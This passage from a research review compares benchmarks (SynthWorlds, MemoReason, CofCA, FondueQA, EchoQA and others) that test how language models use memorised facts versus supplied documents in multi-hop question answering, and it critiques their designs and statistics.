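The first bracket is the share of questions that the model answered with help from memory. The second is the extra share that it answers from the documents when memory can't help. If a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right in the real version, all from memory, and gets the same 80 right in the invented version by reading the documents, the gap is zero. So the gap measures how much memory improves the score, which can be very different from how often the model uses memory. The two are close only in the closed-book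 test, where the model has no documents to read.

### How SynthWorlds builds two matching worlds

SynthWorlds starts from Wikidata, which also supplied the chains in 2WikiMultiHopQA. A program samples a connected set of facts, and a language model gives every named entity a new name of the right type. Related names must stay related, so if Vancouver becomes Metronis, its namesake George Vancouver becomes Altheon Metronis. The question "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?" therefore still makes sense when Ryan Reynolds becomes Derek Veylan.

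The new names must not hint at the old ones. Gu and colleagues give the example of changing Tokyo to "Torioka", which would still suggest Japan. They also move every date by 39 years, which keeps the order of events and the time between them. They leave out measurements such as heights, because a height of 8,848 metres would identify Everest even under a new name.

GPT-5-mini then writes an article about each invented entity. It writes this version first because it has no memorized facts to add about, say, "Yardley Raleth Quor". It then puts the real names back, and the article becomes one about the science fiction writer Robert Silverberg. Finally, the model reads each invented article, with a warning that the names are disguised, and tries to guess the real subject. Gu and colleagues delete any article whose subject it guesses correctly.

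This leaves 6,290 articles in each world and 161,000 facts, for about $372 in model fees. The 1,200 pairs of multi-hop questions follow the MuSiQue method. Each question links two to four facts, and each fact is in a different article. Two researchers compared 798 facts with the articles and found no contradictions, and another approved all 30 question pairs in a sample. At least one error seems to remain, because a sample question for the real world asks when the historian Jules Michelet began living in "Arathon", which looks like an invented name that nobody changed back.

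### From no documents to all of them

Gu and colleagues tested six models, four of them on the multi-hop questions. Each cell below gives the F1 score on real entities, the score on invented ones, and the gap in brackets.

| Model | No documents | One retrieval | Retrieval alternating with reasoning | All gold documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 21.6, 0.2 (21.4) | 49.8, 24.4 (25.4) | 54.3, 38.1 (16.2) | 88.1, 90.1 (−2.0) |
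| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.4, 0.6 (18.8) | 37.3, 17.2 (20.1) | 46.8, 38.3 (8.5) | 75.4, 80.3 (−4.9) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.1, 1.6 (15.5) | 41.0, 20.2 (20.8) | 30.7, 18.4 (12.3) | 66.4, 76.7 (−10.3) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.6, 1.8 (19.8) | 43.5, 22.1 (21.5) | 38.3, 23.6 (14.7) | 73.6, 82.8 (−9.2) |

Without documents, the models score about 20 on real entities and almost nothing on invented ones, as expected if the renaming works.

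A single round of retrieval widens the gap between the two worlds by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and by 1.3 to 5.3 points for the other models, even though it gives them documents to read in both. Gu and colleagues conclude that this kind of retrieval reinforces the models' reliance on memory. But the retriever also did worse in the invented world, where its top five articles for GPT-5-mini included 45% of the gold documents, compared with 56% in the real world. The retriever relies on language models to index the articles, so unfamiliar names may have hurt the search itself.

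The mixed routes probably matter here too. If the search returns the article on *Jaws* but misses the one on Spielberg, a model can fill in his birthplace from memory. It can't do this for the invented Martin Orrel. A retriever that finds about half of the gold documents will often return only some of the documents a question needs.

In the next set-up, the model writes one step of reasoning, searches again using that step, and repeats this up to ten times. The gap narrows to 16.2 for GPT-5-mini and 8.5 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, mainly because their scores on invented entities rise so much. The gap also narrows for the two gpt-oss models, but this is not an improvement, because their scores on real entities fall. Gu and colleagues report that these models had trouble with the prompt format.

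When the prompt contains all the gold documents, plus enough distractors to make ten documents in total, the advantage of real entities disappears. GPT-5-mini's two scores are close enough that the difference may be noise. The other three models do clearly better on invented entities, by 4.9 to 10.3 points. Gu and colleagues attribute this to remembered facts distracting a model from the text, though they don't test this directly.

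### Following links from page to page

The second SynthWorlds task tests navigation instead of question answering. A model starts on one article and has to reach another by clicking links, in at most 30 steps. It can also go back to a page it has visited. The shortest route typically takes five clicks and never more than eleven. The task has 1,000 pairs of start and target pages, again with a real and an invented version of each.

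When they could see only the names of the links, all six models had success rates 15 to 31 percentage points higher in the real world than in the invented one. Letting them read the pages narrowed the gap for every model but did not eliminate it for any of them. With only link names, GPT-5-mini reached the target 50.8% of the time in the real world and 19.8% in the invented one. When it could read the pages, its success rate rose slightly in the real world, to 52.3%, and much more in the invented one, to 30.6%.

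This task gives a more direct view of memory at work, because the models write out their reasoning before each click. On the way to the page for the Brussels metropolitan area, one model wrote that Ghent is in Belgium and probably links to pages about Brussels, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. Gu and colleagues counted the steps in which a model named at least one entity that it had not yet seen:

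| Model | Link names only | Link names and page text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 48% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 15% |

The count was necessarily zero in the invented world. The drop in the second column is harder to interpret. When a model can read the pages, "Belgium" is more likely to appear on one of them, and it then doesn't count as an outside entity even if the model would have thought of it anyway. The counts also don't track the advantage closely. Gemini's count fell by 45 points and its gap shrank by 7, while GPT-5-mini's count fell by only 13 points and its gap shrank by 9.

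### CofCA and the problem of unmatched questions

In *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) had already compared multi-hop questions about real and invented entities, with a looser design. They had a language model replace the names and other key phrases in 300 Wikipedia passages, then translated the passages into Chinese and back to change the wording. A model wrote new two-, three- and four-hop questions for the altered passages. They compared these with 300 existing questions about real entities from each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue.

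GPT-4 scored 59.7% exact match on the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions. On the invented questions, it scored 53.1% with two hops, 44.5% with three and 42.3% with four. Wu and colleagues suggest that contamination inflates the scores on the older benchmarks.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, object that the real and invented sets use different passages and questions, so harder invented questions could explain the whole gap. The objection holds for the main comparison, but a smaller experiment in CofCA is closer to a fair test, because Wu and colleagues altered passages from HotpotQA itself and kept to two-hop questions. GPT-4 scored 71.4% on the originals, 65.6% after the replacement of names and phrases, and 63.5% after the translation as well. The translation step adds no new facts, so the further drop of about two points suggests that wording alone can affect the score.

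CofCA also shows that a model can answer questions about invented facts without working through each step. Wu and colleagues asked each step of the two-hop questions separately. GPT-3.5 answered the full question and both steps correctly 13.3% of the time, but 17.7% of the time it got the full question right while missing at least one step. For GPT-4 the figures were 36.3% and 8.0%. The models couldn't have remembered invented facts, so when they got the full question right but missed a step, they must have been guessing, taking shortcuts through the text, or answering the separate steps unreliably.

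In *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found something similar with invented news. They had GPT-4o write 15 timelines of fictional events, along with news articles and multiple-choice questions about them. Without the articles, GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered 53.6% of a sample of four-option multi-hop questions, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. Glockner and colleagues looked for giveaways in the questions but found none. They suspect that GPT-4 Turbo assigned the correct options higher probability because it is related to GPT-4o, which wrote them. SynthWorlds avoids this problem by having models write out their answers, which is probably why its closed-book scores on invented entities stay close to zero.

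Smaller models showed the same weakness when they were given articles. In some tests, Glockner and colleagues removed the article that identified the bridge entity, which made "unanswerable" the correct choice. In 70% to 91% of their errors, depending on the model, the models picked the option that would have been correct with the full evidence.

### MemoReason: one document, ten disguises

Tighidet and colleagues built MemoReason to keep the task fixed. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo program and Toyota, and prepared 12 questions on each. Each of the resulting 1,200 tasks has ten fictitious variants.

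The 12 questions combine four types with three kinds of answer. A question may require looking something up, doing arithmetic, reasoning about dates, or drawing some other inference. Its answer may change with the new names and numbers, stay the same, or be missing from the document, in which case the correct response is that the answer cannot be determined.

Unlike SynthWorlds, MemoReason replaces quantities as well as names, so it needs rules to keep the documents coherent. If a text mentions fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died, the new numbers must still add up. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions and rules, and 15 people reviewed them over roughly 200 hours. The reviewers corrected almost half of the question-and-answer pairs.

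Every MemoReason question concerns a single document, which the model is always given. MemoReason therefore tests reasoning over one text, but not finding and joining facts across several. Some questions combine two facts, such as how many years passed between two events, but the model never has to search for the second one.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the entities become fictitious.

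| Model | Reasoning, answer changes | Look-up, answer changes | Reasoning, answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.8 | −3.1 | −1.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −8.0 | −7.8 | +0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −7.0 | −7.0 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −6.6 | −5.0 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | −6.5 | −5.4 | −4.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | −6.5 | −4.2 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −6.6 | −1.9 | +1.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | −8.1 | −9.3 | −3.2 |
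| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | −7.8 | −6.0 | −6.0 |

On reasoning questions whose answers change, all nine models lose between 6.5 and 8.1 points, and every drop is statistically significant. The losses are largest on inference questions, at up to 15.7 points. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that models reason better about familiar things.

The other two columns complicate this. Look-up questions need almost no reasoning, yet both GPT-OSS models lose about as much on them. And when the answer stays the same, only three of the nine models lose significantly, even though the document has changed just as much. Part of the loss may therefore come from trouble finding or writing down an unfamiliar answer. Faults in the templates could also contribute. A formula that gives the right answer for the original document might give a wrong one for some of the new values, which would lower scores only on questions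 whose answers change. The reviewers looked for such faults and fixed 15 bad questions in one audit, so probably few remain.

Tighidet and colleagues tested whether losses were bigger on documents full of very common names, as would be expected if familiarity with names were the main cause. They used OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose training data is searchable, and found no clear relationship (a correlation of −0.10, with a confidence interval that includes zero). An average count of names is a crude measure of what a model knows, but the result does not support the familiarity explanation.

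They also replaced only some of the entities. Accuracy fell as the share of fictitious entities rose towards half, then recovered slightly as the document became wholly fictitious. They attribute the dip to knowledge conflict, because a half-changed document contains false statements about entities that the model still recognises. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.7% on the original documents, 91.9% with 80% of entities replaced, and 92.3% with all of them replaced. Of the seven models tested, six recovered by 0.4 to 0.9 points and the other barely changed. Tighidet and colleagues say that this establishes neither significance nor a cause.

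More reasoning doesn't close the gap. GPT-OSS-20B can run at three levels of effort, and its accuracy over all the questions was as follows:

| Effort | Real | Fictitious | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.8% | 87.7% | 3.1 |
| Medium | 94.3% | 89.9% | 4.4 |
| High | 92.7% | 88.3% | 4.4 |

The gaps are smaller than in the previous table because they include the questions whose answers don't change. Both scores peak at medium effort, and the differences between the three gaps could be due to chance. The two OLMo models show a similar pattern. The one trained to write a chain of thought beat the other by 15.0 points on reasoning questions about real entities and by 12.6 points on those about fictitious ones.

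### Do models skip the reasoning and recall the answer?

A simple explanation for the losses would be that models recognise the subject of a familiar question and recite the answer from memory, without working through the question. Tighidet and colleagues call this the Strong Parametric Shortcut Hypothesis. If it is right, a model given a fictitious document should wrongly give the answer that was true of the corresponding real document.

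They found very few mistakes like this. Across the nine models, 1.0% to 3.2% of failed reasoning answers matched the real-world answer.

These figures may be too low. In a follow-up test, Tighidet and colleagues calculated the rate for each question and then averaged over questions, counting those with no failures as zero. They seem to have used the same method for the main figures, because most models' overall rates match the plain average of the three question types better than an average weighted by failures. If so, the actual rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6, reported as 2.0%, could be anywhere from about 2% to 19% of its 325 failures. Even 19% would leave most of the failures unexplained, so the conclusion that recall isn't the main problem still holds.

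A wholly fictitious document is also a poor test of recall, because it contains no familiar name to trigger the memory. The follow-up test therefore kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The rates stayed low, at 2.0% to 3.2% for the four models tested. Stronger evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on only about a tenth of the arithmetic and temporal questions, whereas a model reciting from memory would have given the old figures and failed on nearly all of them. The prompt told the models to use only the document, so they may recite more without that instruction.

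None of this rules out recall in the middle of a chain. Suppose a document dates two events to 1938 and 1949, but the model uses the real date of one of them from memory. Its subtraction will then give neither the document's answer nor the real one, and the test will count this as an ordinary mistake. This kind of recall may matter more for multi-hop questions, because one remembered bridge entity is enough to make the later steps wrong.

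Training experiments also provide evidence that combining facts is a separate skill from recalling them. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026), models trained on puzzles and fictional worlds scored higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA, HotpotQA, MuSiQue, CofCA and the half of SynthWorlds about real entities. They learned nothing about real people or places from the fictional worlds. One model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, improved partly by learning the answer format, but the gains still suggest that a model can get better at multi-hop questions without learning new facts.

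### Why familiarity helps in one benchmark and hurts in the other

When the prompt contains every needed document, models score lower on familiar entities than on invented ones in SynthWorlds, but higher in MemoReason. The choice of models can't explain this difference, because both benchmarks include the two gpt-oss models. The larger one scored 9.2 points higher on invented entities in SynthWorlds and 8.0 points lower on them in MemoReason's reasoning questions. The difference probably comes from how the tests were built or run, and the explanations that follow are conjecture.

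The most obvious difference between MemoReason and SynthWorlds is the text. MemoReason's real documents are original Wikipedia introductions, which the models have very likely seen in training, perhaps many times, and its fictitious documents are edited copies of these. In SynthWorlds both versions are new, so neither has familiar wording. If models read memorised prose more accurately than new prose, MemoReason would show an advantage for real entities that has little to do with knowing facts about them.

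Editing can also damage the text. *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (2026), which used automatic renaming on a different task, warns that new names may change a sentence's meaning or make it less natural, particularly with relations such as "father" and "mother". SynthWorlds converts invented articles into real ones, while MemoReason and CofCA do the reverse. In all three, models scored lower on the converted version, at least when they had the documents they needed. This may be a coincidence, but we would expect the same result if each conversion introduced a few errors like "Arathon".

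Scoring may account for some of the SynthWorlds result. A real person often has several names, and Wikidata doesn't always use the best-known one. For example, one chain includes "William I, German Emperor", but a model might write "Kaiser Wilhelm" from memory and lose most of its F1 score. An invented person has only the name in the document, so the model has to copy it. MemoReason used a language model to grade answers and accept equivalent ones, which removes this penalty.

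Questions about real entities can also be ambiguous in ways that questions about invented ones aren't. Another SynthWorlds question uses "the winner of Matteucci Medal" to mean the physicist Philipp Lenard. Röntgen and Einstein also won it, so a model that has learned this has more possible answers to choose from than one that has only the documents.

Another explanation, which Gu and colleagues prefer, is that memory distracts models. *Improving LLM's Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks* (2025) lends this some support. In that study of dialogue systems, two models kept closer to the facts they had been given, by about 4 to 6 points, when the names were disguised. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) suggests that names could cause distraction by calling up what a model has learned about them. Distraction should be worse in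 SynthWorlds than in MemoReason. Each SynthWorlds prompt has ten documents, most of them irrelevant, and no instruction to ignore outside knowledge, whereas MemoReason supplies one document and forbids outside knowledge.

Unfamiliar names can lower scores for reasons other than lost knowledge. Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, changed only the name of the answer in HotpotQA questions. BERT's exact match score fell from 60.0% to 56.8% with names borrowed from other answers, to 54.9% with names from public databases, and to 49.5% with random letters. All three replacements hide the real answer equally well, so the extra loss with random letters must come from how strange they look. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, replaced names with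 numbered labels. GPT-4o mini then lost 47 points on a test of answering from retrieved documents, far more than any model lost in MemoReason, which uses pronounceable names. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the same labels left scores level or raised them.

Two fairly easy experiments would narrow the possibilities. One would rescore the SynthWorlds answers with a judge that accepts alternative names, to see how much of the reversal remains. The other would reword MemoReason's real documents without changing any names or numbers. If the models then lost most of their advantage on real entities, familiar wording would be the likely cause, and the 6.5 to 8 points would be weak evidence of how models use remembered facts.

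## Answering when part of the evidence is missing

A closed-book test removes every document. Researchers can also withhold just one, so that the model has the evidence for one hop and must supply the other from memory. A model that still answers correctly may have combined a fact from the remaining document with one it remembered.

How much a correct answer reveals depends on which document is missing.

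| Document withheld | Document supplied | What memory must provide | Is "Cincinnati" in the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film article (first hop) | Spielberg's biography | Spielberg directed *Jaws* | Yes |
| Biography (final hop) | Film article | Spielberg was born in Cincinnati | No |

Without the biography, the model can only answer correctly from memory or by guessing. If the film article is missing instead, the model can copy "Cincinnati" from the biography without knowing who directed *Jaws*. So a correct answer is much weaker evidence of recall when the first-hop document is missing.

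Another problem with withholding the film article is that Spielberg's biography almost certainly mentions that he directed *Jaws*, in which case the model still has both facts. Wikipedia articles often overlap like this, so deleting a gold document doesn't guarantee that the fact is missing from the remaining documents.

Search systems create the same gaps by accident. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* reports that an ordinary system, tested on 1,000 MuSiQue questions, had failed to retrieve a required passage for 382 of the questions it got wrong, or 69% of its errors. Evidence for later hops is missing most often. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* reports that the retrieved text contained the needed fact for 68.5% of first hops but only 18.5% of fourth hops. This makes sense because the question names the start of the chain, and the search system has to find the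 rest. Withholding the evidence for the final hop is therefore a more realistic test than withholding it for an earlier hop, as well as a more informative one.

### FondueQA: one document for each fact

*FondueQA* (Frey, 2026) deals with overlapping documents by including each needed fact in exactly one document, so deleting that document removes the fact from the supplied evidence. The questions are also new, which lowers the risk of contamination.

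Models filled the gaps more successfully when the missing fact concerned a popular entity, as one would expect if they learn best what appears most often in their training data. Cheng and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when a document contradicted what the model remembered. On the most popular questions, measured by monthly Wikipedia page views, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B kept to their remembered answer nearly 80% of the time, almost double the rate for the least popular. *Jaws* is therefore an unusually easy example, and the same model would score much worse at filling gaps on a benchmark full of obscure films.

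Frey also found that the document identifying the bridge entity can help more than the document containing the answer. A model given only Spielberg's biography could copy his birthplace from it, but to identify the biography as the right place to look, it needs the missing fact that he directed the film. With the film article, it has Spielberg's name and can recall his birthplace as if asked about him directly. Fame may also contribute, because many chains go from a minor film to a well-known director, and a model is more likely to recall the director's birthplace than who made the film.

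Frey found that models may state a fact correctly in isolation but fail to use it when the prompt omits that fact and contains other parts of the evidence. Plausible competing entities make this worse and can lower exact match by up to 15 percentage points. For example, the prompt might contain the film article and the biography of a different director, born in Paris, instead of Spielberg's. A model that would answer "Cincinnati" if asked where Spielberg was born may then answer "Paris".

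The typical effect is smaller than fifteen points, which is the largest, but real retrieval probably produces this situation often, because a search that misses the right biography tends to return similar ones. The result also weakens the common assumption in this literature that a model that can recall a fact in a closed-book check can use it whenever it needs to.

### Removing the first document from MuSiQue

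In *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025) mainly studied how document order affects models, but they also removed the first-hop document to see whether models were reasoning or guessing. They used the 2,417 answerable development questions in MuSiQue, each with up to 20 documents. They separately asked the model the first-hop question with no documents (for *Jaws*, this would be who directed the film) and sorted the results by whether it answered correctly.

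They ran the test on Qwen2.5 7B and on Flan-T5 xl, an older Google model with 3 billion parameters. Qwen answered either directly or after a chain of thought, and a version fine-tuned (trained further) on MuSiQue answered directly. The table gives selected accuracies in per cent, before and after the removal.

| Hops | Did the model know the first fact? | Qwen, direct | Qwen, chain of thought | Qwen, fine-tuned | Flan-T5 xl |
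|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 26.0 → 20.8 | 40.3 → 14.8 | 63.9 → 36.2 | 53.8 → 39.1 |
| 2 | Yes | 33.6 → 33.3 | 40.2 → 30.0 | 57.5 → 52.2 | 51.1 → 46.8 |
| 3 | No | 28.6 → 29.1 | 38.5 → 27.1 | 57.7 → 54.4 | 41.3 → 39.7 |
| 3 | Yes | 30.8 → 29.0 | 30.8 → 39.7 | 40.7 → 41.6 | 36.6 → 53.7 |
| 4 | No | 29.7 → 28.8 | 24.3 → 24.3 | 56.2 → 57.2 | 40.1 → 40.1 |
| 4 | Yes | 22.8 → 22.8 | 20.7 → 23.9 | 54.3 → 54.3 | 39.3 → 42.9 |

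The two-hop results are good evidence that memory fills the gap. With a chain of thought, Qwen lost 25.5 points when it didn't know the missing fact and 10.2 when it did. If the two groups of questions are otherwise comparable, knowing the fact made up for

$\frac{25.5 - 10.2}{25.5} = 60\%$

of the loss. The same calculation gives about 81% for the fine-tuned Qwen and 71% for Flan-T5 xl. The groups may not be fully comparable, because a model that knows the first fact probably knows more about the whole subject.

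The models were prompted to use only the supplied search results. Huang and colleagues therefore conclude that models fall back on memory even when instructed not to, and the two-hop results support this conclusion.

Most three- and four-hop scores, by contrast, barely changed when the first fact was missing from the documents, whether or not the model knew it. Where the model didn't know the fact, memory of it can't explain the steady accuracy. Memory of the whole answer can't explain it either, because Flan-T5 xl got only 3.1% of the MuSiQue questions right with no documents at all, yet it scored about 40% on long questions whose first fact it didn't know and couldn't read. It must have found most of those answers in the remaining documents. The final document still contained the answer, so the model could have followed the rest of the chain from the middle or picked out a phrase of the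 right type. Some of the other documents may also have repeated the missing fact, a flaw that FondueQA was designed to avoid.

Huang and colleagues describe these longer cases as failures to detect gaps in the model's knowledge, since the model should have declined to answer. That criticism is fair, but a model that answers when it should decline isn't necessarily answering from memory.

A few scores rose after the removal, by as much as 17.1 points for Flan-T5 xl on three-hop questions. Some of this may be noise. Judging from the percentages, Qwen knew the first fact for only about 214 of the three-hop questions and 92 of the four-hop ones, so changes of a few points in those rows mean little. The large gains occur only where the model knew the fact. Removing a document also shortens the prompt, which might help a small model, but that wouldn't explain this pattern. The document may have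 interfered with the model's recall of a fact it already knew.

The sorting is imperfect because a model can store a fact but fail to produce it when asked once. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study from Google Research and Technion, tested much stronger models for this problem. According to Dickson's *GPT-5, Gemini-3 recall lost facts via reasoning* (2026), the study found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had 95–98% of the tested facts in their weights but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. If Qwen behaves similarly, it could recall some of the facts in the "no" rows once it wrote out its reasoning, and the comparison would understate how much memory helped.

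### EchoQA and the knowledge that models leave unused

Cheng and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2024, in work presented at a workshop the following year. Their benchmark, EchoQA, covers the four relations between memory and context described earlier: supportive, complementary, conflicting and irrelevant. The complementary questions, such as the one about the shape of Z-man's planet, are the ones with a missing hop.

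The benchmark is specific to each model, with context written or selected to go with facts the model had already answered correctly. The MuSiQue portion uses questions for which the model knew one of the facts but not another, and supplies only the paragraph for the fact it didn't know. Other portions cover invented organisms based on real ones, facts about well-known and obscure entities, and common sense. Every question is multiple-choice with an "unknown" option, and even the mildest instruction tells the model to combine the given information with its own knowledge.

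The table shows the percentage of complementary questions about the invented organisms for which each model chose "unknown". "New fact only" means the prompt gave the fact the model couldn't know and left out the one it could know.

| Model | No context | New fact only | Both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 65.8 | 46.1 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.5 | 59.9 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.1 | 76.1 | 12.5 |
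| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.9 | 62.7 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.1 | 58.5 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 40.3 | 81.3 | 28.6 |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise the rise from the first column to the second. Five of the six models became less willing to answer when given a fact they needed, and most models' accuracy on this portion also fell. They conclude that context suppresses memory.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. Without context, a model knows only what an invented organism's name suggests, so "unknown" is a sensible answer. Llama 3.1 70B chose it only 23.9% of the time, so it was mostly inferring or guessing. Some of the rise to 62.7% may just reflect less guessing, which also lowers accuracy on a multiple-choice test. Only o1 behaved as one might hope, often declining to answer without context and answering more once it had some.

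The second and third columns make a better comparison because the third adds only a fact that the model had already stated correctly on its own. Adding it cut Llama's "unknown" answers from 62.7% to 0.1%. So the model had the knowledge and could do the reasoning, but still failed to combine them when the prompt left that fact out. Across all four portions, including MuSiQue, every model was more accurate with both facts in the prompt than with one.

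This could happen because the documents discourage recall or because the model never works out which fact it needs. The irrelevant questions help to separate these explanations, because each is a direct question about something the model knows, accompanied by one to four unhelpful documents. GPT-4o still answered "unknown" 50.4% of the time, Llama 3.1 70B 55.1% and Qwen2 7B 80.6%. These questions have no missing hop to identify, so the documents must have discouraged recall. But o1 answered "unknown" only 6.1% of the time, and with firmer instructions to use its own knowledge, every model did so less than 5% of the time.

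Cheng and colleagues also read 200 cases in which Llama 3.1 70B had answered correctly without the context but incorrectly with it. In 93.5% of them, the model relied on the context and the answer options, sometimes responding that it had too little information. Because all 200 cases were selected as failures, this figure doesn't measure how often context suppresses memory.

On their project page, Cheng and colleagues describe the behaviour as a learned default of deferring to context. They suggest that models learn it because developers train them on examples that can be answered either from a supplied text or from memory, and rarely on ones that require both. They didn't test this hypothesis.

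All six models date from 2024, and o1 differed from the others, which is a good reason not to assume that current models behave the same way. Later work has repeated the claim more often than it has rerun the experiment. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) takes as its baseline that models disregard their learned answer in over 60% of cases, whatever the context and the field of knowledge. But the original figure was for scientific knowledge, and the o1 result shows that it doesn't hold for every model when the documents are irrelevant. FondueQA comes closer to a replication. Frey confirms that models with partial evidence can fail to use facts they know, but ties the failure especially to competing entities, which is a narrower claim than suppression by any context. The GPT-5 query rewriter is evidence on the other side, since it kept naming bridge entities before the search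 had found them.

### Too much memory or too little

Huang and colleagues told their models to use only the documents, but found that they still used memory when they shouldn't have. Cheng and colleagues found that models neglected their memory when they should have used it, even though the prompt told them to use their own knowledge as well. The prompts can't explain these results, because if their wording were the main influence, the findings would be reversed.

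The choice of models doesn't look like the main cause either. Both studies include a Qwen model with about 7 billion parameters, and the two models are one generation apart. The older one was the most reluctant to answer in EchoQA, and it seems unlikely that its immediate successor would rely too much on memory. But nobody has run the same model through both tests, so this is a guess.

The tasks differ in two ways that probably matter more. Huang and colleagues always removed the first hop, which left the answer in the prompt. In EchoQA's questions about Z-man and the invented organisms, the context identifies something and the model must recall the rest, so it has no supporting text to copy the answer from. The second difference is that EchoQA offers an "unknown" option. Huang and colleagues' prompt didn't, and in the direct setting it ended with an opened answer box that the model had to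 fill. An unsure model will therefore produce an answer in Huang and colleagues' study and choose "unknown" in EchoQA, even if it uses its memory the same way in both.

The results also conflict less than the conclusions do. In the two-hop chain-of-thought test, Qwen2.5 lost 10.2 points on questions whose missing fact it could state when asked, which reflects the kind of unused knowledge Cheng and colleagues describe. It still kept much of its accuracy on those questions because it used memory for some of them. Huang and colleagues consider this too much use of memory because their ideal is none at all, while Cheng and colleagues consider similar behaviour too little because they compare it with perfect recall.

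Even the ideal of using no memory is hard to define. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, use a question about which character in a long text can't eat brandade. The text says only that Stuart has been vegan for years, so the model has to know that brandade contains fish. Their prompt tells models to answer entirely from the context, yet they count "Stuart" as correct. In tests where the text stated both facts, they found that models often cited incomplete evidence. A model might omit a line because it already knew the fact or because it cited carelessly, and the citation alone doesn't show which.

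Telling models to abstain when evidence is insufficient doesn't ensure that they do. Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, gave 12 models this instruction along with questions that lacked sufficient evidence, and they still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of them. This range is too wide to support a general claim that models are reluctant to go beyond their documents. The results don't show reliance on memory either, since unsupported answers may be guesses. Xiao adds that training models to abstain may reward recalled answers, because the training process doesn't distinguish correct answers by their source.

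Training seems able to push a model toward either its memory or the supplied documents. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model for using reliable memory. When the context was wrong or mixed, the method improved accuracy by an average of 22.89% over a more standard form of the same training on questions the model could answer without the context.

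Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, took 800 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. They prepared four contexts for every question: one with no useful evidence, one with part of the evidence needed, one with just enough, and one with extra material. They then trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B on these contexts in different ways and checked when each copy answered.

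| Training | Abstained when evidence was insufficient | Answered when evidence was just sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Only examples with enough evidence | 0% | 100% |
| All four contexts, with a penalty for answering too early or too late | 93.4% | 83.3% |

The zero is partly due to training, which gave the first copy no examples of abstaining. A third copy, trained to judge whether it was sure of each question, answered only 57.0% of the time when the evidence was just sufficient. So the same small model could answer too readily or abstain too often depending on its last few hundred training steps, which lends some support to Cheng and colleagues' suspicion about training.

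The method with the penalty gave unsupported answers to 9.5% of a separate set of unanswerable questions. It did worse than a rival method on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where Sato and colleagues found that contexts with familiar names but no bridge fact remained difficult. That dataset's template questions often involve films, directors and spouses, so a context that lacks the right director can easily mention a different one.

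## When a document contradicts a remembered fact

Researchers can supply a document that contradicts the model's memory instead of withholding one. For example, they might change Spielberg's birthplace from Cincinnati to Toledo throughout his biography and see which city the model gives. Most studies of this kind test a single fact, and the multi-hop versions build on them.

When a document contradicts a fact the model remembers, the result is called a context-memory conflict. Sun and colleagues, following an earlier survey, distinguish it from two other kinds of knowledge conflict. In an inter-context conflict, the documents contradict each other, as when one biography gives Cincinnati and another gives Toledo. In an intra-memory conflict, the model's knowledge is inconsistent, so it may answer "Cincinnati" to one wording of the question and "Phoenix" to another.

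### Counting the answers

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the question without documents and record the answer.
2. Produce a document that supports a different answer of the same type.
3. Ask the question again with that document in the prompt.
4. Count how often the model gives its original answer, the document's answer, or something else.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, summarised the result as a memorisation ratio:

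$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the model gives its original answer, and $p_s$ is the share on which it gives the substitute from the document. The ratio leaves out all other answers, which can be a large share. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) lists one of Longpre and colleagues' results as 17% original and 47% substitute. The ratio is 17/64, or 27%, but the model gave neither answer on the remaining 36% of questions. A low ratio therefore doesn't mean that a model read the document correctly.

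### Four studies that seem to disagree

Longpre and colleagues trained versions of T5, a Google model, to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They then took passages containing the correct answer and replaced it with another name of the same type. In one edited passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered "Germany". Models trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, kept the original answer up to 20% of the time. Those trained on NewsQA, based on news articles, kept it up to 75% of the time.

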